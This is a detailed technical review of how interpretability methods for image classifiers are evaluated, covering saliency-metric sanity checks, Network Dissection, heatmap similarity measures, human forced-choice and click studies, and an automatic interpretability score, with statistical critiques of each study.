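Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested several scores on one small classifier and 10,000 photographs. They compared four heatmap methods with an edge detector, which ignores the network. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input came last.

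They suggest that replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it. An edge detector also ranks large plain areas as unimportant, and removing those areas loses little information. Both effects would matter for channel 212, whose wires are thin edges.

The ranking of methods also varied from photograph to photograph. The highest agreement for any score was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means random rankings and 1 means the same ranking every time. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

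Their scores were also correlated in the wrong direction. With a good heatmap, removing the most important pixels first should cause a large drop, and removing the least important first should cause a small one. For a given heatmap method, the two drops should therefore be negatively correlated across photographs, but the correlations were positive for all five methods, from 0.11 to 0.77. A likely reason is that some photographs lose their classification easily whichever pixels are removed. Subtracting the result of removing the same photograph's pixels in random orders would reduce this effect.

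Recent studies also find that scores agree only partly. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests models that read documents, one faithfulness score correlated at about 0.5 to 0.65 with several others, but two scores did not correlate with any of the rest. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a new score that correlates at 0.63 with faithfulness correlation, an older score that measures whether the output changes as the explanation predicts when random sets of features are removed. The new score's correlation with infidelity, which uses small random changes instead, was only 0.12.

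*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting results partly to studies using different replacements for masked pixels and different masking thresholds. Fixing these settings makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show which settings are right. All of these studies scored explanations of a model's output, so the scores might agree better or worse for hidden units.

*Poly-CAM* (2022) calls looking at the heatmap the gold standard and argues that scores should never replace it, because they are computed on unnatural images. But people tend to prefer a map that outlines the object, and an edge detector can produce such a map without using the network.

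### Randomising the network

The weight-randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues addresses this weakness. It usually randomises one layer at a time, from the output downwards. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. For a hidden unit, the randomisation has to start with the unit's own incoming weights, because the layers above it don't affect its activation.

Møller and colleagues ran a version of this check on 100 photographs, measuring the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. The average correlations for nine methods ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, so on average no method produced nearly the same map after randomisation.

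Researchers have since disputed how much the check proves. One objection is that a map of random noise also passes, since it correlates with nothing. Another is that similar maps can be correct. Suppose a photograph shows a wire fence in front of a white wall. A trained mesh detector will respond along the wires, but so will most random filters, because only the wires provide any contrast. A faithful map would highlight the wires in both cases. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first, so some similarity between the maps is expected.

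Ra-NEM makes its maps from the classifier's hidden activations, so randomising the classifier would ruin even a map that only outlined objects. Møller and colleagues are therefore wrong to interpret Ra-NEM's low correlation of 0.05 in this check as evidence that its maps don't simply outline the object. Failing the check is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing it is little evidence that the map is right.

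### Agreement with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* compares a unit's activation maps with regions that people have labelled. Its dataset, Broden, combines several collections of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They mark every pixel above the threshold in the enlarged activation maps and calculate the intersection over union (IoU) for each concept:

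IoU = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked, labelled or both

Suppose channel 212 marks 10 million pixels, the label "fence" covers 20 million, and 4 million pixels are in both. The IoU is 4/(10 + 20 − 4) = 0.15. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04.

Marking so few pixels limits the possible score, so that threshold is stricter than it sounds. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels and all the unit's marked pixels fall inside it, the IoU is 0.5/10 = 0.05. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels could never pass. The exact limit varies, because the calculation uses only images with labels from the same category. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU thresholds change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

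Network Dissection also tested whether arbitrary directions in a layer match concepts as well as individual units do. It replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, with random mixtures that preserved all the information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This useful null baseline shows that the original channels matched the labels much better than arbitrary directions did.

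Human raters judged that the labels from *Network Dissection* described 71% of the units in that layer, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages include only units for which raters had agreed with an existing human interpretation.

The score is limited mainly by the list of labels. If the dataset has labels for fences, rackets and nets but none for mesh, channel 212's responses to rackets and nets will lower its score for "fence", and it will look like a poor fence detector instead of a good mesh detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only a small fraction of units score above 0.04 even in ResNet, the most interpretable network in the original study, and that an overlap doesn't show what role the unit plays in the network.

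Labels are even less suitable for judging attribution maps. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may recognise a car partly from the road, so a correct map could extend outside the labelled car. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. The empty space on its left distinguishes it from an 8, but an outline of the digit would exclude that space.

### Concentrated or spread out?

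The Hoyer measure describes how concentrated a heatmap is. For a map x with n pixels:

H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, √n is 2, so the denominator is 1:

| Pixel values | ‖x‖₁ | ‖x‖₂ | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 2 − 1.26 = 0.74 |
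| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its score, but adding a constant does. Adding 1 to every pixel of the second map gives (4, 2, 1, 1) and lowers its score from 0.74 to 0.29. This matters for RISE because its background values are usually above zero. Two researchers could get very different scores from the same RISE map if only one subtracts the background.

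The Hoyer measure also ignores position, so ten bright pixels score the same whether they form one spot or are scattered across the image. Colin and colleagues used it to test whether concentrated features are easier for people to interpret, and they added a second measure to account for position. They compressed each heatmap as an image file and divided the compressed size by the uncompressed size. Grouped pixels compress better than scattered ones, but a completely uniform map also compresses well, so this second measure can't replace the Hoyer measure.

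Samek and colleagues used file size too. On ImageNet, the heatmaps averaged 154 KB for layer-wise relevance propagation, 164 KB for the older deconvolution method and 177 KB for gradients. Their deletion scores ranked the methods in the same order. In *DocXEval*, three measures of this general kind correlated with each other at about 0.54 to 0.66. However, none of them measures faithfulness. A map with one bright pixel in a random place gets a perfect Hoyer score, and a unit that responds to a whole fence should have a spread-out map.

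### Comparing two heatmaps

A researcher needs a similarity score to compare two methods on the same unit and photograph. Suppose heatmap A has the values 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in a row of six pixels. In heatmap B, the brightest point is one pixel further right, so the values are 4, 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Heatmap C has the same brightest point as A but the other values in reverse order: 10, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

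| Measure | What it compares | A and B | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation | Values above and below each map's average | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Spearman correlation | The ranking of the pixels | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| Overlap of the top pixel | Whether the brightest pixels coincide | 0 | 1 |
| Structural similarity | Average, spread and pattern within a window | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is more similar) | How far brightness must move to turn one map into the other | 0.3 pixels | 1 pixel |

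C is more similar to A than B is on three of the measures, and B is more similar on the other two. Structural similarity equals the Pearson correlation here because the maps have the same average and spread, the example treats the row as one window, and it leaves out the small constants in the usual formula. On real maps, structural similarity is averaged over many small windows.

To check whether two heatmaps agree on the most important spot, researchers can measure the overlap of their top pixels, usually the top 5% or 10%. Earth mover's distance is better when a small shift between the maps doesn't matter, such as when one of them comes from a coarse grid. It requires both maps to have non-negative values and the same total. Spearman's correlation can be misleading when the object is small, because most of the ranked pixels are then background, and their order may be noise.

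P-values for these measures should not treat every pixel as a separate observation. Neighbouring pixels in a heatmap have similar values because the method enlarged or smoothed a coarser grid. A correlation of 0.1 would be about 22 standard errors from zero with 50,176 independent pixels, but less than one with the 49 values of a 7 by 7 grid. Even those 49 values aren't independent, because objects usually extend over several cells. It is safer to calculate one similarity per photograph and see how it varies over many photographs.

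Centre bias makes unrelated maps look similar. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so many units respond most strongly there. The heatmap method can add its own bias. Møller and colleagues noticed that methods such as RISE and Grad-CAM++ tended to produce rounded, smeared maps, probably because of smoothing. If the same bright centre accounts for half the variance in each of two maps and the rest is unrelated, their correlation will still be 0.5.

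A null baseline for comparing heatmaps should change only the unit. A different unit's heatmap on the same photograph does this, because it keeps both the centre bias and the position of the objects. The same unit's heatmap on another photograph keeps the centre bias but loses the position of the objects. Shuffling the pixels destroys the heatmap's smoothness and bright centre, so almost any real pair of heatmaps will score higher than a shuffled one.

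Suppose the RISE map and the activation map for channel 212 have a correlation of 0.70 on a photograph of a fence, and about 0 with shuffled pixels. But if the same RISE map has an average correlation of 0.55 with the activation maps of 50 other channels, most of the agreement comes from the photograph and the methods. The other channels should come from the same layer and be active on the photograph, since a channel with no response has an empty map.

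Colin and colleagues compared RISE with HSIC, another method that covers parts of the image. They took the brightest point of each HSIC map and looked up its brightness on the RISE map for the same feature and image. On a scale where 0.5 is the map's average brightness and 1 is its maximum, the median scores for the six models ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. This is strong agreement, but the brightest point for a different feature on the same image might also score well above 0.5, especially if both features respond to an object in the centre. Without scores for different features to compare against, we can't tell how much of the agreement is specific to the feature.

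## Do the images and heatmaps help people predict what a neuron does?

To test whether people learn anything from a unit's images, researchers show them the images and ask them to predict the unit's response to new photographs. A good deletion score or a strong correlation between two heatmaps doesn't show whether people can make these predictions. Someone could study nine photographs of fences, an image of a lattice and a full set of heatmaps for channel 212 and still not know how it will respond to a tennis racket.

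### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task that most later studies adapted. For channel 212, a trial would go like this:

1. The participant sees nine reference images on one side of the screen that activate the channel very strongly, and nine on the other side that activate it very weakly. All 18 are photographs or all 18 are synthetic.
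2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One comes from those that activate the channel most, such as a fence, and the other from those that activate it least, such as a beach.
3. The participant picks the photograph that she thinks activates the channel strongly. She does this by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which also records her confidence.
4. The program reveals the correct answer and moves on to the next trial.

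This is a two-alternative forced choice, meaning that the participant has to pick one of two images, so blind guessing gives 50%.

Ten people took part in the first experiment, which used channels of GoogLeNet and the method from *Feature Visualization*. They were right 82 ± 4% of the time with feature visualisations and 92 ± 2% with photographs, where ± gives two standard errors. With no reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time. On the trials they got right, they were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for judging the visualisations.

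In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with visualisations. The advantage of photographs is therefore well supported, but its size could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 points. When participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, their scores fell to 73% with photographs and 64% with visualisations. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants scored slightly higher on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

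Photographs have an advantage in this task because the two test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of the explanation is to predict responses to natural images. But a participant can also succeed by matching something that only happens to appear in the reference images. If most of channel 212's references show a tiger behind a fence, someone who believes that the channel detects tigers will correctly choose another photograph of a tiger behind a fence, even if the channel actually responds to the fence. The 92% accuracy therefore shows that people can recognise another image that strongly activates the channel, which doesn't require knowing what causes the response.

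### Choosing between two covered photographs

Someone who knows what activates a channel should be able to predict how its activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this, again on GoogLeNet, with 18 questions per participant. Each question showed two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

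Each of five groups of 50 crowd workers saw a different type of reference image. The two lead researchers also answered every question with every type:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | The two researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four visualisations | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
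| None | 60% | 62% |

Crowd workers scored 60 ± 3% without references. With visualisations, they scored 68 ± 4% according to the paper's abstract and 67 ± 4% according to its results section. They did significantly better with any type of reference than with none, but no type was significantly better than another, which is evidence against the idea that visualisations are especially good at showing causes.

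People could also beat 50% without the references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area. People who saw the references scored only about four points higher than these rules.

However, some of these questions would be hard even for someone who understood the channel perfectly. For example, if a fence fills the photograph, plenty of mesh remains visible wherever the square is placed. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, so part of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves. The user studies of MACO and VITAL later used versions of this task.

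### Five sets and nine networks

In 2023, Klein and Brendel, working with Felix Wichmann, tried to find an upper limit on how well people can interpret visualisations. They asked participants to match five sets of photographs that represented different units. They concluded, in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, that visualisations are not a sufficient explanation. In a task that pairs five sets with five others, random guessing gets one pair right on average, and all five right once in 120 attempts. The answers aren't independent, though, because someone who is sure of four pairs can find the fifth by elimination.

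*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task from 2020 to compare nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. For each network, at least 63 crowd workers answered 40 questions each, which gave 30 answers for each of 84 randomly chosen units.

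With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Photographs again helped more than visualisations, even for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. However, that network's visualisations helped more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

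The scores depended heavily on the test photographs. In the standard version, these came from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs instead, starting around the 99th percentile. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with visualisations dropped almost to 50%.

They interpret this as evidence that people understand a unit's overall behaviour poorly. However, the less extreme photographs might show a different feature from the references. Channel 212's references all show mesh, for example, but a photograph near the 99th percentile might show a teapot. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because each unit's activations formed one smooth peak. But photographs of mesh and teapots can still form a single smooth peak if their activations overlap. The participant would then fail because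 the references left out one of the features the unit responds to. That would be a fault in the explanation, but it wouldn't show that either feature is hard to understand.

The study also produced ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, a public dataset of more than 130,000 answers about 767 units. About 76,000 of the answers passed all the quality checks. The researchers released it mainly to help others develop automatic scores, since testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000.

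All these experiments tested individual neurons or channels, using visualisations from a method published in 2017, so they provide little evidence about how well people would do with sparse-autoencoder features or images from newer generators.

### Answers by elimination

Several participants in the 2020 experiments said the weakly activating references had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image. In 2026, Colin and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that participants were choosing by elimination. If the weakly activating references include corn and one of the two test photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what activates the unit.

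The control experiment kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Accuracy in the forced-choice task can therefore exceed 50% without useful strongly activating images, by an amount that depends on the network.

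Whether this is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The weakly activating photographs contain information about the unit, so people can legitimately use them to predict its response. But the score then overstates how well they understand what activates the unit.

Colin and colleagues cite scores from the nine-network study of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. They subtract each network's control score and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its control and ViT-B/32 scores 27 points above (26.4 with the rounded figures).

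Subtraction isn't the usual way to correct for guessing, though. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and otherwise has a probability c of getting it right. Her accuracy p will then be k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

The correction divides by 1 − c because ResNet-50 can be at most 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 can be up to 46.4 points above its own. The last two rows below are the author's arithmetic from the published percentages:

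| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original accuracy, p | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the control, c | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| p − c | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| (p − c)/(1 − c) | 0.575 | 0.569 |

The corrected scores are nearly tied, and rounding the original 83% and 80% to whole numbers could be enough to change which is higher.

Sampling error makes the reversal even less certain. If we treat every answer as independent and assume 2,520 answers per network in the original study, the standard errors of the four percentages are 0.75, 0.80, 0.98 and 1.16 points. ViT-B/32's 3.4-point advantage after subtraction combines all four percentages, so its standard error is 1.9 points (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) and its 95% confidence interval is −0.3 to 7.1. With the usual correction, ResNet-50 leads by 0.006, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.06. The true intervals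 are wider, because answers by the same person or about the same unit tend to be similar.

The 6.4-point difference between the two control scores is better supported, with an interval from 3.4 to 9.4 points under the same assumptions. So the control shows that networks can have different baselines, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret than ResNet-50.

Even the control score is only an estimate of how often people get the answer right by elimination. Photographs from the middle of the ranking might resemble the wrong test image and mislead participants, in which case someone with no strongly activating references might score above 60%.

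### An untrained network as the baseline

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, used a different baseline, a network that had learned nothing. They were studying whether a network can learn useful features without labels, by keeping the patterns that vary most in natural images. To test whether people could recognise those features, they ran this task for 50 channels in the last layer:

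1. Take the 48 photographs that activate a channel most and the 48 that activate it least.
2. Divide each group into two sets of 24 by putting every other photograph in the ranking into the same set.
3. Show one set as the target, with two other sets below it, one from the same end of the ranking and one from the opposite end.
4. Ask which of the two sets better matches the target.

Blind guessing again gives 50%. After exclusions, between 33 and 38 people took part for each network, and each answered 100 questions:

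| Network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Trained with labels on a million images | 96% |
| Every layer trained without labels on 10,000 images | 87% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| Only the last layer trained without labels | 60% |

The untrained network's 68% is the most useful number for judging other studies, because it means that accuracy well above 50% is weak evidence that training has given a channel a meaningful feature. Random filters still respond more to some photographs than to others, perhaps because of differences in colour or contrast, and people can notice a small tendency like this more easily across 24 photographs than in one.

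However, the 68% reflects more than guessing, because the untrained channels do respond to something and participants recognised it. Training only the last layer gave a lower score than no training at all, so the baseline also depends on more than whether the network has learned anything. These experiments used the 50 channels with the highest variance in each network, which may not be typical.

This task measures whether a channel's photographs visibly belong together, much as the comparison of within-unit and between-unit similarity does. Like the forced-choice task, it can't show whether people have found the right cause. Comparable tests with feature visualisations or heatmaps would need the same condition, with images made for an untrained network.

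### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which participants cannot find the answer by ruling out a wrong image. In both tasks, participants see a feature visualisation made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs and a RISE heatmap for each photograph. In the first task, they click where they expect the feature to appear in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

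They compared sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large collections of images for use in many tasks: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP (similar to CLIP).

To choose comparable features, the researchers took one photograph for each of 559 categories and found the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model. They left out features active on more than 10% of image patches. Because some features were important for several photographs, the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. A pilot had suggested that testing more features was a better use of the budget than testing each one more often.

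Of about 440 people recruited online, 377 passed the quality checks and were included. They gave about 13,400 answers, or roughly 36 each.

The click score starts with the heatmap's brightness at the clicked point. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no brighter than that point, and let m be the share that are no brighter than the map's average. The score s is:

s = 0.5·p/m, if p is below m

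s = 0.5 + 0.5·(p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the new photograph shows a fence in one corner and channel 212's heatmap is bright only there. Because a few bright pixels raise the average, 70% of the pixels might be no brighter than the average, so m is 0.70. A click on the fence lands on a pixel at least as bright as 94% of the map (p = 0.94), so the click scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click on grass with p = 0.35 scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

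For the descriptions, the researchers calculated two scores:

- **Plausibility** measures whether the description fits the photographs. They cut a square of 96 by 96 pixels around the brightest point of each of the nine heatmaps, and averaged CLIP's similarity between the description and the nine squares. The average for descriptions paired with images of different features was 0.19.
- **Agreement** measures whether people describe a feature in the same way. It is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, according to a network that turns sentences into embeddings.

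A feature can score well on both plausibility and agreement and still have the wrong description. If nine squares show fences and everyone writes "wire fence", both scores will be high even if the unit also responds to rackets and nets. CLIP isn't given the unit's activations, so its output can't show which property of the fence activates the unit. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that this way of scoring is only a proxy.

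### What does a click score of 0.5 mean?

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, but it's really the score for clicking on a point of average brightness. A person who clicks at random lands below the average with probability m and then scores 0.25 on average. Otherwise, she scores 0.75 on average. Her expected score is therefore:

0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m

This equals 0.5 only when m is 0.5. With an m of 0.70, as in the fence example, random clicking scores 0.40. Maps with one small bright area usually have a higher m, so random clicks score lower on them. This puts models with more concentrated heatmaps at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better in the study.

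A bigger problem is that real participants don't click at random. Someone who ignores the references will probably click on the main object. Each feature in the study was among the most important for classifying a particular photograph, and the number of trials suggests that participants clicked on those same photographs. If so, the features were probably often on the main object, and people could score well by clicking there without understanding the features.

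The two ViTs trained on labels might benefit more from this than the foundation models, because they learned specifically to identify the labelled object. Colin and colleagues criticise the forced-choice task because its baseline differs between models, but the click task could have the same weakness. Testing a group that saw only the new photograph, without references, would show each model's true baseline.

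The researchers could also run a check without new participants. Each photograph has three features per model, so they could score every click against the heatmaps of the other two. If clicks meant for one feature scored nearly as well on the others, most of the score would come from finding the object.

### Comparing the six models

The scores for each model were as follows. The click scores are medians on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second row uses the same clicks as the first but scores them with HSIC heatmaps:

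| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click score with RISE | 0.803 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.714 |
| Click score with HSIC | 0.692 | 0.738 | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.578 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

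ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are consistently less interpretable than ordinary classifiers of the same size.

The choice of heatmap method affects this conclusion. With HSIC, ViT-B still comes first, but its lead over DINOv3 falls from 0.064 to 0.014, and ViT-S drops from second place to fourth. The rank correlation between the two sets of click scores is 0.714, which is not statistically significant with six models (p = 0.11). The paper describes the broad order as preserved, which is fair for ViT-B's lead over DINOv2 and SigLIP but not for its lead over DINOv3 and CLIP.

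The plausibility results are more robust. CLIP was one of the six models and was also used to score the descriptions, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other networks. The two ViTs always came first and second, and SigLIP always came last. CLIP fell from third to fifth when BLIP was used for scoring. Using whole photographs instead of small squares also changed the results little.

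The features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match in the second one. Leaving out the unmatched features changed each model's median click score by at most 0.033, so this instability doesn't explain the results.

The differences between models are also small compared with the variation within each model. Epsilon squared measures the share of the variation in ranks due to differences between groups. Colin and colleagues call a value of 0.012 negligible when they check how closely the two heatmap methods agree for each model. The published test result for their main comparison of click scores gives about 0.013, if the test used one value for each of about 8,900 clicks. Single clicks are noisy, so real differences between models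 could still produce a small value. But knowing which model a feature came from would help very little in predicting whether someone can locate it.

### Locality and the limits of six models

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that might explain the scores. They measured locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's heatmaps are, by averaging the Hoyer measure over each feature's nine RISE maps. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

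These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six models. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 with six models runs from 0.38 to 0.99. The paper describes its correlations as Spearman correlations, but with six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation cannot fall between 0.89 and 0.94. The 0.91 is therefore probably a Pearson correlation, which a single unusual model can strongly affect.

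The researchers correlated three scores with eleven properties, including performance on three tasks, two measures of how concentrated the heatmaps are and six measures of similarity to human vision. Seven of these 33 correlations had a p-value below 0.05, when we would expect one or two by chance. If we divide the 0.05 threshold by 33 to account for the number of tests, only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant. This correction is strict because the three scores are closely related, but it suggests treating the other results as hypotheses.

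The same uncertainty affects the claim that interpretability is unrelated to a model's performance. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with an interval from about −0.93 to 0.54. The correlation between plausibility and the ability to divide an image into labelled regions was −0.77. Neither is statistically significant, but a comparison of six models could easily miss a real trade-off.

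In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units and found no reliable relationship between how well people understood a unit and how localised its activation maps were, or how rarely it was active. They studied ordinary neurons and channels, so sparse-autoencoder features could behave differently. Models with concentrated features could also score higher on average even if concentration makes no difference within a model. Colin and colleagues have scores for thousands of features, so they could test this by correlating locality with click scores within each model.

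### Which of the images helped?

Participants in the 2026 study always saw the visualisation, photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell which of them were useful. They might have relied only on the photographs. The best evidence is still the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, where replacing four of the nine photographs with visualisations made no difference. Neither did blurring everything except the most important patch, which gives much the same information as a heatmap.

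That result may not apply to the click task, where a heatmap shows directly what kind of place to look for. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning participants to five groups, which would see photographs alone, photographs with heatmaps, photographs with a visualisation, all three, or no references. Everyone would then click on the same new photographs, and comparing the first two groups would show the effect of adding heatmaps.

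The researcher should score those clicks with a different heatmap method from the one used to make the references. Someone who has just seen nine RISE maps may have learned where RISE places bright spots, even when those spots miss what the unit responds to.

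## Can software stand in for the human judges?

Experiments with people are too slow and expensive to cover a whole network. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore keeps the forced-choice task but replaces the participant with a measure of image similarity, and calls the result the Machine Interpretability Score.

### Calculating the score

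For channel 212, the calculation goes like this:

1. Rank the photographs in ImageNet's training set by how strongly they activate the channel, and take the 200 highest and the 200 lowest.
2. At each end, set aside the 20 least extreme photographs as test images and divide the other 180 into 20 sets of nine. This gives 20 tasks, each with nine strongly activating references, nine weakly activating references and two test images.
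3. In each task, use DreamSim to compare both test images with all 18 references. For each test image, calculate its average similarity to the strong references (S₊) and to the weak ones (S₋).
4. Subtract to get D = S₊ − S₋. A high D means that the test image looks more like the strong references.
5. Convert the difference between the two test images' values of D into a probability p of choosing correctly.
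6. Average p over the 20 tasks.

In step 5, let h be the test image that activates the channel strongly and l the one that activates it weakly. Then:

p = σ( (D(h) − D(l)) / α )

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is 0.16. If D is the same for both images, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. One trial with invented similarities might look like this:

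| Test image | S₊ | S₋ | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fence (correct) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Beach | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |

The difference is 0.43. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.69, and σ(2.69) is 0.94.

The formula printed in the paper multiplies the difference by α, but the paper's results fit division by α instead. DreamSim's similarities are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4. Multiplying it by α = 0.16 would limit p to 0.65, yet the paper reports groups of units that average 0.99.

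Zimmermann and colleagues used a random 5% of the 767 units in the nine-network study's dataset to choose α, so that the scores covered roughly the same range as people's accuracy. α is the only setting they fitted to human data. Changing it stretches or compresses the scores but hardly changes how the units rank, so the fitting can't explain much of the agreement with people.

### Agreement with people

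Across the 767 units, the automatic score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. With about thirty answers per unit, that accuracy is only a rough estimate of how well people understand the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues put the noise ceiling, the highest correlation any score could reach with these data, at 0.82. The automatic score is already close to that ceiling, so researchers would need more human answers to show that another score is better.

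Across networks, the correlation was 0.98 (0.94 for ranks), but much of it probably comes from differences in task difficulty. People scored about the same on all nine networks in the standard task. The 14 results being correlated also include other conditions for two of the networks, some with less extreme test photographs, and these harder conditions probably account for much of the spread in human accuracy.

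Two other similarity measures also correlated strongly with human judgments across networks but did not do well across units. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with LPIPS, the correlation across units fell to 0.50. With DISTS, which compares the structure and texture of two images, it was 0.70. A strong correlation across networks is therefore weak evidence that a score works for a single unit.

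The researchers also tested predictions they had made in advance. They scored every unit in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that people had not yet seen, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 people did the forced-choice task on these units. They did significantly better on the high-scoring units, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones, than earlier participants had done on random units.

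This shows that the score does not merely fit the old dataset. Its correlation with the new answers was 0.85, but choosing units from the two extremes raises a correlation. The 0.80 figure is therefore a better guide to how the score performs on ordinary units.

### Does the score reward elimination?

Like people, the software can find the answer by elimination, as rearranging the formula shows:

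D(h) − D(l) = [ S₊(h) − S₊(l) ] + [ S₋(l) − S₋(h) ]

The first bracket uses only the strong references, and the second uses only the weak ones. In the invented trial, the brackets equal 0.33 and 0.10. If we replaced the strong references with photographs that reveal nothing about the channel, the first bracket would be about 0, but p would still be σ(0.10/0.16) = 0.65. The formula therefore gives credit for elimination. Zimmermann and colleagues describe matching a test image to the weak references as one of two ways to solve the task.

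The size of this effect on real scores is unknown. Colin and colleagues ran their control experiment with people, and nobody appears to have published the same control for the automatic score. It would require only a second calculation, with mid-ranked photographs as the strong references, and no participants.

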